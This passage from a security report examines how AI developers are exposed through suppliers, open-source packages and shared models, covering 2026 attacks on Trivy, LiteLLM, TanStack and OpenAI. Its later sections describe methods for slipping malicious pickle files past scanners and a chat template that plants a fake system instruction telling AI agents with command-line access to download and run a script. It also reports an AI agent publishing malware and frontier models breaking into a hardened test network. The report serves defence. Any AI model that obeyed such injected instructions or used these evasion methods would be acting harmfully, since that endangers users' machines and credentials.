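In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a particular system with its owner's permission. A red team imitates an attacker with a goal, such as copying the weights, and looks for any route that works. RAND's requirements become much more demanding as the levels rise. At SL3, the outside team needs substantial funding, access to designs and code, and permission to play the part of a disloyal employee. Giving testers the designs makes the test more realistic, because RAND advises developers at this level to assume that some attackers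 have studied the system for longer than the people who built it.

If a team of testers gets through, that is the clearest evidence that the path is open. If they fail, the developer learns only that these people couldn't do it in the time they had, so "four testers failed in three weeks" is a more useful entry for that path than "secure."

A developer can authorize a red team to attack its own machines, but not a volunteer's PyPI account or an inference provider's servers, so the paths that collaboration creates are likely to get the least testing. The developer can partly make up for this by assuming that a supplier has already been compromised, giving the red team the supplier's access, and seeing how far the team gets. For a company like Tarn, this could be as simple as adding a harmless package to the build pipeline and having it try to read the deploy key.

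### Scans from outside

A scanning firm compares what a company's machines reveal to anyone on the internet, such as the versions of the programs they run, with lists of known flaws. It doesn't need the company's cooperation, so it can cover thousands of suppliers. Black Kite, which sells such assessments, found critical unpatched vulnerabilities at 34.2 per cent of 18,160 AI companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026).

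That figure comes from a vendor that earns more when its customers worry about their suppliers. It may well be an accurate count of companies with old software, but it doesn't measure how many companies an attacker could enter. In its own earlier work, Black Kite (2026) judged that only 58 of the more than 48,000 flaws published in 2025 were a genuine, discoverable and exploitable threat to companies' supply chains. Its researchers reached that number by reviewing 1,240 high-priority flaws by hand, according to SecurityBrief US's *Black Kite says 58 CVEs pose critical supply threat* (2026). Most flaws labelled high-priority evidently aren't much use against a supplier.

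Inspecting systems from inside reveals far more flaws. Orca Security, another vendor, examined the live cloud systems of more than 1,200 organisations and reported that 99.9 per cent of fixable AI vulnerabilities remained unpatched. Tarre (2026), in *Most AI cloud vulnerabilities remain unpatched, Orca says*, adds that 81 per cent of the organisations using AI packages had at least one known vulnerability. If these figures are even roughly right, most companies that use AI have an unpatched flaw, so finding one at a supplier does little to help a developer predict whether that supplier will suffer a break-in.

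Scans are still useful for comparing suppliers and for noticing changes. A supplier that leaves a well-known flaw unfixed for two months, when its competitors fixed it in a week, probably has other problems, so a bad result is a reason to ask questions. But a clean result isn't a reason to raise the rating, because a scan won't show who holds which keys, how many copies of the weights exist or whether a former contractor can still log in.

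### Incident records

Records of past attacks can help estimate how often each path is attacked, but they miss a great deal. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar collected about 2.2 million developer discussions connected with AI projects. Only about 1 per cent contained an obvious term such as "vulnerability" or "CVE" (the label for a publicly catalogued flaw). A classifier the researchers trained classified 14 per cent, or 312,868 discussions, as security-related. As a check, they labelled a hundred random posts that contained none of the obvious terms and found that 18 were about security. Discussions can't give a rate of attack, but these results suggest that anyone who counts only formal reports will miss most of the security problems developers run into.

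The public record of attacks is least complete for the most capable attackers. Many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A developer that relied on the public record would therefore overrate its protection against states.

Records are more useful for showing which methods attackers are using now. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using automated hacking tools designed for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The announcement gives no rate, but it indicates where *p* is rising. Familiar mistakes have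 become more dangerous because attackers can now look for them faster and in more places.

### AI attackers on simulated networks

The newest kind of evidence comes from letting an AI model attack a simulated company network, called a cyber range. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds these ranges to measure what models can do. AISI acknowledged that its earlier ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of them, a small and weakly defended network.

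AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network has three separately managed groups of Windows machines, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a special workstation for administrators, and software on the machines that looks for attacks. The models started with a network connection and no passwords. AISI told them only to recover the stored, scrambled form of the research group's main administrator password. The models worked out new techniques and built their own tools when existing ones failed.

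Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all twelve of its runs. Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if its true success rate on this network were below about 78 per cent. The median run took 15.4 hours, about three times the five hours in the headline, and cost 168 dollars. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and 429 dollars.

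None of this measures how likely a model is to break into a real developer. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Nobody was on duty to respond to alarms, a Windows feature that protects passwords was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Other differences could make a real break-in easier or harder. Real companies have many cloud services, forgotten old systems and employees who could be deceived, while Zero Energy had none. AISI also thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

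Results on real products were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges on actual software and hardware, in which the model has to find flaws that nobody has reported. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63 per cent on easy challenges, 30 per cent on medium ones and 39 per cent on hard ones, roughly two to four times the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. (That GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones suggests that people aren't very good at predicting what a model will find difficult.)

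For rating paths, the most useful number in Zero Energy may be the 168 dollars that an attack on a hardened network cost. The attack also needed no expert, which weakens RAND's ordering of attackers by resources and skill. RAND's feasibility scores date from 2024, and RAND warned that some might change substantially. Anyone who still uses them should assume that the weaker classes of attacker can now do more than the scores indicate, at least against networks where nobody answers the alarms. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) similarly concludes that progress in AI changes the calculation of risk for every organisation.

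Safeguards on the public versions of these models give defenders some time, but perhaps not much. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones. The gap later narrowed, although AISI cautions that open models may not match the most recent jumps in capability. If a path's rating depends on attackers lacking a model this capable, the rating should expire within months.

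### Writing the rating down

A useful entry for a path states the weakest class of attacker that could probably get through, the evidence for that judgement, and the date it was made. For an inference provider it might read: "As of October 2026, a criminal group could probably take the weights, based on an outside scan and the provider's answers to our questionnaire. Nobody has tested this." The lack of testing is the part to act on, because a test usually costs less than replacing the provider.

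If someone insists on percentages, trying several is better than defending one. Values of 0.3, 1 and 3 per cent for each of forty independent links give totals of about 11, 33 and 70 per cent. No board should treat any of these totals as a forecast. But if the same path comes out worst under every reasonable set of numbers, the developer can start there without knowing which set is right.

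## Using open-source packages and build tools

In 2026, attackers reached AI companies through ordinary open-source software at least three times, in March, May and October. Each time, the victims had good reason to trust what they installed. The attacks show how the package path on Tarn's map works in practice and which controls would have blocked it.

### What happens when a developer installs a package

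When a developer types one command to install a package, a program called a package manager looks it up in a registry, picks the newest version that the developer's rules allow, works out which other packages that version needs, and downloads them all. Registry staff don't read each new version before it becomes available.

The package manager may then run some of the code it has downloaded. Many packages include a script that compiles parts of the package for the user's machine or fetches extra files, and npm has traditionally run such scripts automatically. The script has the same permissions as whoever started the installation, so it can read any file or password that person can read.

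Python offers attackers another way in. A package can add a small file, with a name ending in .pth, that Python runs every time it starts, even for a program that never uses the package. The package's ordinary code also runs whenever a program loads it. (Some model files can run code when a program loads them, too.)

An AI company's build machines are valuable targets for such code because they often hold keys to the cloud services where the company rents processors, tokens for model hubs and inference providers, and the credential used to publish the company's own releases. LiteLLM, the package at the centre of two of the attacks, lets programs call more than a hundred models from different companies through a single interface, so a server that runs it is likely to hold keys to several of those companies' services.

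### March 2026: from a scanner to a data supplier

Trivy is a free program that scans other software for known flaws. The security company Aqua Security maintains it, and many companies run it in their build pipelines. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's own pipeline and stole a powerful access token. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The replacement also took several days. A thief with one token that still worked could have used it to copy the new credentials, according to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026).

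On 19 March the attackers published a malicious release of Trivy. They also tampered with old releases of the add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub. Projects usually refer to an add-on by a version tag, a label that its owner can move to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the add-on's 77 tags (Aqua's account also gives the number as 75). For each tag, they took the latest genuine code, changed one file, and attached the original author's name, dates and description. The changed file searched the machine's memory and more than fifty file locations for passwords and keys, encrypted what it found, and sent it to a web address that resembled Aqua's. It then ran the real scan, so users saw normal results.

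The malicious release was available for about three hours and the tampered add-on for about twelve. On 22 March the attackers, who still had access, put two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a registry for packaged programs. Those stayed up for about ten hours.

LiteLLM's build pipeline ran the scanner Trivy without specifying a version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that every step shared one environment, where LiteLLM kept its permanent publishing credentials. Trivy could therefore read the token for publishing to PyPI, which it did not need. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the bad LiteLLM releases to a token exposed through Trivy.

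The attackers used the token on 24 March to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. The last malicious copy of Trivy had been removed from Docker Hub about 33 hours earlier, and Aqua had been publishing guidance for users since 20 March. LiteLLM's developers probably had more than a day to prevent the attack by cancelling the token.

According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the malware in the first of the two versions ran when a program loaded one part of LiteLLM. The second version added a .pth file, so the malware ran whenever Python started. A bug in that file made it launch copies of itself until the machine crashed, which is how the company FutureSearch noticed the malware. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that hundreds of bots flooded the public warning on GitHub with messages, and that someone using the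 owner's account closed it.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, say about 40 minutes. The security company Integrity360 puts the first upload at 10:39 UTC and the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours later. The consultancy lilMONSTER gives two hours and 32 minutes, a figure it attributes to PyPI. The 40-minute estimate is hard to reconcile with Integrity360's timeline, in which FutureSearch, the first to report the malware to PyPI, found it 69 minutes after the first upload. A company checking its own records should search the full three hours, since covering the longer period takes little extra work.

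The download counts differ mostly because they cover different things. Shi's AI Notebook, in *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*, gives 46,996 downloads of the two compromised versions in 46 minutes. lilMONSTER's figure of more than 119,000 covers a longer period and includes telnyx, a second package the attackers compromised, so both could be right. According to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, LiteLLM normally had over 95 million downloads a month, or about 100,000 every 46 minutes. lilMONSTER says that 40 to 50 per cent of users hadn't pinned a version. If their installations took the newest one, one would expect roughly 47,000 downloads in that time. None of these figures is a count of victims, because one build machine may download the same package dozens of times a day.

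The malware stole cloud credentials, keys for logging in to other machines, database passwords, keys to AI services and cryptocurrency wallets. One affected company was Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, Mercor described itself as one of thousands of affected firms, and it was the first to publicly admit a breach.

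The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor, including 939 gigabytes of source code (SANS Internet Storm Center, 2026). Mercor confirmed the attack but not the amount taken (VPNCentral, *Mercor confirms cyberattack tied to LiteLLM compromise*). Meta stopped working with Mercor, according to OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026). By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions over contractors' personal information, including biometric data and screenshots of their computers, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

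The AI developers at the end of this chain could have been exposed even if their own software contained neither Trivy nor LiteLLM. A data supplier's knowledge of its customers' orders also reveals something about how they train their models, which is the sort of knowledge that RAND warned is hard to protect.

### May 2026: TanStack and OpenAI

TanStack is a family of free JavaScript packages for building websites. On 11 May attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). They got in by exploiting the ability of anyone to propose a change, which open projects depend on.

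1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated job ran the proposed code, as it did for every proposal, but with more access than a stranger's code should have.
2. The code put tampered files in a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps to speed up later jobs. TanStack's release pipeline used the same cache.
3. The release pipeline loaded the tampered files. They read a temporary publishing token from the pipeline's memory and used it to publish the malware on npm.

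*A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* describes an earlier attack on Ultralytics, a computer vision package, that also moved from a proposed change, through a cache, to the publishing pipeline.

The malware then spread using credentials it had stolen. NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, counted at least 169 affected packages by the next day, including those Mistral publishes for its customers. TanStack learned of the attack from an outsider, and npm's rules on removing packages that others depend on kept the malicious files available for hours, according to devtake. LiteLLM escaped this time because its software, which can call Mistral's models, does so directly over the web and never installs Mistral's package.

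At OpenAI, the malware ran on two employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the attackers got into a small number of internal code repositories that those employees could access, and stole some credentials from the repositories. The company found no sign that the attackers had reached customers' data or altered its software.

But those repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. A signature lets a computer check that an app comes from OpenAI, so a thief with the certificate could have made a fake ChatGPT app that passed the check. OpenAI replaced the certificates for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. It also arranged for new Mac apps signed with the old certificate to fail a separate Apple check. The infection of two computers therefore meant that every Mac user of OpenAI's apps had to install an update.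 OpenAI gave them until 12 June because cancelling the old Mac certificate immediately could have blocked people from installing genuine apps or opening them for the first time.

OpenAI had already started rolling out a setting that makes package managers block very new releases. According to the company, the setting would have stopped the download, but the two computers didn't have it yet.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, suffered a ransom attack through the same packages. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) concludes that the attackers got no further than the company's GitHub environment. Containing an attack like this is a reasonable goal, since some bad package will eventually get in.

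### October 2026: LiteLLM again

LiteLLM tightened its pipeline after March, but attackers published malware through it again on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traced the attack to 27 May, when someone at the company accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it, and an attacker used it 136 days later.

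The tool contained a GitHub token so that its agents could propose changes to code. That job needs very little access, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's powers. GitHub also treated it as having already passed two-factor authentication. The attacker took the token on 10 October, used it the same day (according to The Hacker News's timeline) to steal two engineers' tokens, and then waited eleven days.

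LiteLLM normally had a good defence against unauthorised releases. An engineer had to start each release, and a special account that worked only on a device in the office had to approve it. But in the week of the attack, the company had temporarily let any two engineers start and approve a release between them so that it could release fixes more often. The attacker, who had two engineers' tokens, first tried to get a change to the release process approved in the normal way. When that failed, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction and pointed the pipeline at a lookalike repository called "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI". The attacker then used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it.

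Wang acknowledges that the owner's token could also have removed the office-device rule. But using the engineers' tokens drew less attention, and an attacker forced to remove the rule instead might have alerted the company sooner.

The bad version was on PyPI for a little under two hours, and the cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could run. By 26 October, no company had publicly confirmed a resulting breach. Australian police have charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack, but the October attacker has not been identified.

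### What would have stopped them

The table gives a judgement for each control, assuming that people had set it up properly before the attack. "Users" are the companies that install a package, and "publishers" are the projects that release it.

| Control | Who applies it | Trivy, March | LiteLLM, March | TanStack, May | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions with hashes | Users | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
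| One-day wait | Users | New releases only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blocked install scripts | Users | No | No | Probably | No |
| Isolated builds | Publishers | Probably | Yes | Yes | No |
| Short-lived credentials | Publishers | Probably | Probably | No | Probably |
| Trusted publishing | Publishers | No | Yes | No | No |
| Signed provenance | Both | Partly | Yes, if users required it | No | No |

### Pinned versions

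Pinning a package means naming the exact version to install, preferably with its hash, so that the installation fails if anyone has changed the file. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that its official Docker image escaped the March attack because the image's dependencies were pinned. If LiteLLM had also pinned Trivy, the attackers would probably not have got LiteLLM's publishing token.

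Pinning a dependency to a version number alone is less secure than pinning it to a hash. Companies that had pinned the Trivy add-on to a tag still got the malware because the attackers had moved the tag, and GitHub displayed the word "Immutable" next to the tampered tags. PyPI has closed a similar gap by refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old (Willison, 2026).

Pins also need to cover every component that the pinned code fetches. Some companies had pinned the Trivy add-on by hash to a copy from before 9 April 2025. That copy was genuine, but it fetched a second component by its tag, and that component was malicious.

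Pinning creates maintenance work, because a pinned package stays at the same version until somebody changes the pin. Known flaws build up if a company doesn't keep its pins up to date. Tools can propose the updates automatically, but a company that accepts every proposal without reviewing it gets little more protection than if it hadn't pinned its packages.

### A waiting period

A waiting period helps protect developers when they change a pin. The package manager refuses any release younger than a set age, in the hope that somebody will have found any malware by then. All the malicious releases in these attacks were gone within a day, so even a 24-hour wait would have kept them out. Willison called such waits "our best defense right now".

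Checking a release's age would not have stopped the tampered Trivy tags, because they pointed to code with forged dates going back as far as 2021.

Malware can still be found if everybody waits, because security companies examine new releases as they appear. FutureSearch found the March attack as a victim of it, but in October a researcher at one of these companies, Upwind, reported the bad version 27 minutes after it went up. The control depends on these companies continuing to do this and on attackers not adapting. For example, malware that does nothing for its first two weeks would get past most waiting periods.

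The more serious drawback of waiting is that it delays urgent fixes. When a project publishes a fix, attackers can study the change to find the flaw. LiteLLM (2026) warned in October that AI agents let attackers do this immediately, before users have upgraded. If a company needs ten urgent fixes in a year, waiting seven days for each means running software with a flaw that attackers know about for a total of seventy days, compared with ten days if it waits one day for each. These attacks give little reason to prefer seven days, although a few extra days would help against malware that takes longer to find.

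The company also needs a way to skip the wait for security fixes. A person should first confirm the fix through a source outside the project's own accounts, such as a national cybersecurity agency or another company's analysis, and look at what changed. The project's label isn't enough, because attackers can label a malicious release as a security fix, and in March they were using the LiteLLM owner's GitHub account. Checking a small fix takes perhaps an hour, much less than the week's wait.

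LiteLLM releases fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry before it publishes them. Users with access to the registry can therefore update before attackers can study the published fix to learn how to exploit the flaw. Other users still get the fix on the same day as attackers.

### Blocked install scripts

Package managers can refuse to run scripts during installation, which would probably have stopped the TanStack malware. In varunsharma07's forum thread *Postmortem*, a commenter quoted TanStack's explanation that the malware ran from an installation script, and asked why package managers hadn't disabled such scripts long ago.

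The other attacks didn't need an install script. The LiteLLM malware ran when a program loaded the package or when Python started, and companies run Trivy deliberately. Blocking install scripts also breaks some legitimate packages, so developers have to keep a list of exceptions. That list should be short for most projects, and blocking takes little enough effort to be worthwhile even though it would have stopped only one of these attacks.

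### Isolated builds

If each job in a pipeline runs on a separate machine with only the credentials it needs, a bad component can steal much less. The March attack on LiteLLM depended on the scanner's access to the publishing token. Afterwards the company began to separate its unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. Aqua's own products provide evidence that separation works. It builds the commercial version of Trivy on different systems and with different credentials from the open-source version, and found no sign that the attack had reached the commercial version.

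TanStack's jobs looked separate but shared a cache, which was enough to let the attack succeed. The security firm Lupin & Holmes says a tool it sells had flagged this exact combination 25 days earlier. In June, GitHub changed a default so that its standard download step blocks strangers' code in the riskiest kinds of job unless a project deliberately allows it.

Isolation makes builds slower and harder to maintain. TanStack turned its caches off, and The Register's *TanStack weighs invitation-only pull requests after supply chain attack* reports that the project also considered a more drastic option, accepting changes only from people it had invited. That would have given up much of the benefit of being an open project in order to fix a problem with one automated job. Separate caches add a few minutes to each build and seem like a better choice.

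Isolation wouldn't have helped in October, because the attacker had the owner's powers and could have changed any setting that enforced it.

### Short-lived credentials

A credential that expires within an hour is useless to a thief the next day. Such a short lifetime would probably have protected LiteLLM in March, when the attack seems to have come more than a day after the theft. In October the master key was over four months old. TanStack's publishing token was already temporary, but the malware used it immediately after reading it.

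Expiry works best with least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. If LiteLLM's agents had held a token that only allowed them to propose changes, the attacker would have needed a reviewer to approve any changes.

Short-lived credentials take some engineering to set up, and if the service that issues them fails, releases stop. Certificates like OpenAI's can't expire after an hour, because users' computers need to accept them for months. A developer can keep these certificates out of code repositories and let only the signing system use them.

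After a theft, the order in which a team cancels and replaces credentials also matters. The Trivy team replaced its credentials gradually, which avoided interrupting its work but may have let the attackers copy the new ones. Cancelling all credentials before issuing new ones can stop releases for a day. LiteLLM accepted similar disruption in October, when it removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it knew was safe.

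### Trusted publishing

With trusted publishing, a project's maintainers tell the registry which build pipeline may release its packages. The pipeline proves its identity each time and receives a token that lasts a few minutes, so the project has no permanent password that could be stolen. LiteLLM decided to adopt trusted publishing after the March attack, which it would have prevented because the thieves would have found no PyPI token to steal.

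Publishing with temporary tokens from a trusted pipeline takes little effort, but it makes the pipeline a target. According to TanStack's postmortem, which traeai's *Postmortem* reposted, the attackers got their code into the trusted pipeline and took its temporary token, without ever stealing a permanent npm token. In October, the attacker simply triggered a release through LiteLLM's pipeline.

A project that uses trusted publishing still needs a person to approve each release, on a device that an attacker can't reach over the internet. LiteLLM had that arrangement until the week of the attack. Keeping it would have slowed releases for a few days.

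### Signed provenance

Provenance is a verifiable record of who made a file, from what source and by what process. SLSA is the most common standard for provenance in open source. A build pipeline that follows SLSA signs a provenance statement for each package it makes, and a user's software can check the signature before installing the package.

The malicious TanStack packages passed this check. *TanStack Compromised* (Lupin & Holmes, 2026) and *TanStack shipped a postmortem for the 42-package npm compromise* (GDS K S, 2026) both report that the packages carried valid SLSA provenance. Both reports come from outside analysts, but TanStack's description of the attack makes their finding credible. The attackers published from inside the real pipeline, so the provenance records correctly named it.

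LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" malware in October. Aqua's Trivy pipeline seems to have done the same in March, because GitHub's list of malicious files includes a signature for the bad release.

A provenance check therefore catches malware that an attacker uploads without going through the pipeline. Attackers uploaded the March versions of LiteLLM this way, along with two malicious copies of Trivy on Docker Hub that had no matching release on GitHub. Checking signatures would also have exposed the tampered Trivy tags, since GitHub had signed the original changes and the attackers' replacements were unsigned.

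Users could get more from provenance records by checking their contents as well as their validity. A rule that LiteLLM must come from "BerriAI" might have caught the October release, but only if the record named the repository that the pipeline had used. Such rules take work to write for each package. Many packages also have no provenance records, so a company that requires them everywhere will be unable to install much of its software. It makes more sense to start with the packages that run next to valuable credentials.

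Provenance is also useful after an attack. If developers discover that an attacker controlled a pipeline for an hour, the records show which files it made in that hour.

### Paying maintainers

People often propose paying the volunteers who maintain important packages. Some kinds of attack exploit a lack of money or time, and a maintainer with a steady income has less reason to sell a project. In one case from the *Retrospective Survey*, an attacker bought the web domain and GitHub organisation of polyfill.io, a service that many websites loaded code from.

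Funding would have helped less against the attacks of 2026. Aqua is a security company, and LiteLLM has paying customers, a director of security and outside investigators, yet attackers got into each of them twice within weeks or months. Funding could have paid for someone to review TanStack's automated jobs or watch for unexpected releases, but only if the project had spent it on that.

Spreading money evenly would also be expensive. Giving $1,000 a year to each of the 11,508 packages that Cesarano and Monperrus counted would total about $11.5 million a year, and $1,000 doesn't buy much security work. A company like Tarn could instead pick the five or ten packages that run closest to its release key and pay for a specific job on each, such as moving it to trusted publishing or separating its caches. Every other user of those packages would benefit too, including Tarn's competitors, which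 is probably why so few companies do this.

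## Using shared models and datasets

A model or dataset from an outside source can do harm in two ways. The file can run hostile code on the machine that opens it, much as a malicious package does. It can also load safely but contain a model that someone trained to misbehave, or data that will make models trained on it misbehave. The first is an ordinary security problem with fairly good remedies, but nobody has a dependable remedy for the second.

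### Files that run code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object to a file and rebuilding it later. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, adopted it as its official format in 2018. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can make Python call almost any function installed on the machine. Normally they call functions that create tables of numbers, but an attacker can write a file that calls functions that read passwords or start other programs. Python follows the instructions while it loads the file, before anyone uses the model.

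Researchers have warned about the security risks of the pickle format since 2011, but it remains common. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that about 45 per cent of Hugging Face repositories with at least a thousand downloads a month contained a pickle file. Of the hundred most downloaded models, 29 were available only in this format.

Hugging Face released an alternative to pickle called safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file starts with a table that gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves, which the loader copies into memory. The format cannot represent function calls, so an attacker who controls the file cannot put instructions in it for the loader to run. However, many publishers who switch to safetensors leave the old pickle file in the repository, and a program that loads that file instead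 is still exposed.

### How code gets back in

To run a model, a program needs the weights and other files from the repository that specify how the layers fit together and how to format a conversation.

One of these is a configuration file, which can name Python files that define the model's structure. The loader will run those files if the user has turned on the trust_remote_code setting. On 24 November 2026 an AI agent published a fake Llama model on Hugging Face that worked this way, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which relays findings from the security company JFrog. The hostile code ran before the loader had read any weights, so the format of the weights made no difference. Five hours later the same account published a second model, which contained no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face.

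Loaders also have flaws. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined five popular frameworks and five hubs. They found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run code even when the user had chosen a setting advertised as secure, including the Keras framework's "safe mode". Some of these settings rely on files that describe the model in plain data instead of pickle. But a loader has to build whatever the data describes, so a description that can name functions can make the loader run them, as a pickle file can. The researchers also surveyed users and found that reassuring names and documentation led people to trust these settings more than they should.

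The chat template is easier to overlook. It is a small program that arranges each conversation in the form the model expects. It usually runs in a restricted environment where it can't touch the rest of the computer, but attackers have found ways to use it without that access. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models in GGUF, a format that people use to run models on their own computers. In three of them, a trigger phrase made the template insert a fake system instruction telling any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

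The other two came from an account called Mir2k and had a Windows remote-control program hidden at the end of the model file, in a part that loaders never read. Days after uploading the files, Mir2k changed their chat templates so that the model would begin every answer with a command that would unpack the hidden program if a user copied and ran it. Safetensors would have blocked the hidden program, because its loader rejects files with extra data at the end, but it wouldn't have blocked the template change, because models in safetensors have chat templates too.

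Datasets can carry code as well, and a malicious one compromised Hugging Face's own servers.

### Scanners and how attackers evade them

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded models. Most of them read a pickle file's instructions without running them, and check the functions it would call against a list. A blocklist contains functions known to be dangerous, so it misses dangerous functions that nobody has thought of. An allowlist contains functions known to be harmless, and it raises many false alarms because every modelling library needs its own functions.

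Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, measured how much four scanners miss. Two were open-source programs and two were services that Hugging Face uses. The researchers tried three approaches:

- **Hiding the pickle.** Five common frameworks will open a pickle file inside an archive, a compressed file or several layers of both. The researchers found 22 such routes and put the same blatant attack at the end of each, one that any scanner ought to recognise. On 19 of the routes, all four scanners missed it.
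- **Stopping the scanner.** They found nine ways to build a file that makes a scanner crash or give up but that the modelling software still loads. Seven worked against all four scanners.
- **Using unfamiliar functions.** They searched Python's standard library and three popular add-ons for functions that look harmless but that an attacker could use to run commands, read files or help with either. They found 133, and an open-weight AI model wrote working attacks for 104 of them. The best scanner missed 89 per cent of the 133, and the others missed nearly all.

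The companies' replies suggest that fixes will stay incomplete. The scanning company Protect AI upgraded its service, and Keras closed one route. The maintainers of TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models, said the route in their software was an intended feature. NVIDIA closed one route in its NeMo toolkit but postponed closing another for a year, because doing so would have made the software unusable.

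Scanners have improved. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) repeated one of these attacks in *ShadowPickle*, and six of eight scanners caught it. But their own attacks got past the improved versions. The most effective puts the attacker's code under the name of a component that allowlists approve, and it evaded ten scanners 63 per cent of the time. The researchers believe it is also the first attack to get past PyTorch's restricted loader, which is now on by default and blocks calls to functions outside a short approved list.

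Each additional scanner adds less protection than an independent one would, because scanners share lists, methods and even parts of their code. The same trick often defeats several at once.

Attackers don't always need new techniques. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, March 2026) describes a supposed language model that was really a 10-kilobyte pickle file, which gave an attacker control of any machine that loaded it. The file had been up for three days, and every scanner on the site had either reported no issue or not yet checked it. Its size was a warning sign, since the weights of even a small language model take up hundreds of megabytes.

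### PickleBall

PyTorch's restricted loader also refuses many legitimate models because its allowlist is too short. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15 per cent contained a model that the loader would refuse. Some library makers respond by turning the restriction off for all their users.

PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, analyses each library's source code to make a separate list of the functions that a genuine model from that library needs, and blocks everything else during loading. The researchers tested it on 84 malicious models, some real and some written for the test, and on 252 harmless ones. It blocked all 84 attacks, loaded 79.8 per cent of the harmless models, and added about 2.6 per cent to the loading time.

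Blocking 84 out of 84 attacks is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with missing up to about 3.5 per cent of similar attacks. Attackers who know about PickleBall will also try different ones, and could try to build them from functions that the list permits. The more immediate problem is that PickleBall refuses a fifth of benign models, and an engineer with a deadline may well respond by loading the file without it. A refusal is better treated as a reason to look for a safetensors copy than as evidence that the model is malicious.

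### How flagged models spread

A scanner's warning helps only if the people who use the model see it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* tracked 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database had flagged. The researchers searched public GitHub code for the models' exact names, then traced public demo apps that used them and models that others had built from them.

| Where the flagged models turned up | Count |
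|---|---|
| Flagged models named in public code | 3,757 (22 per cent) |
| Code repositories naming at least one | 5,040 |
| Software packages from such repositories | 185 |
| Later models built from a flagged one | 419 |
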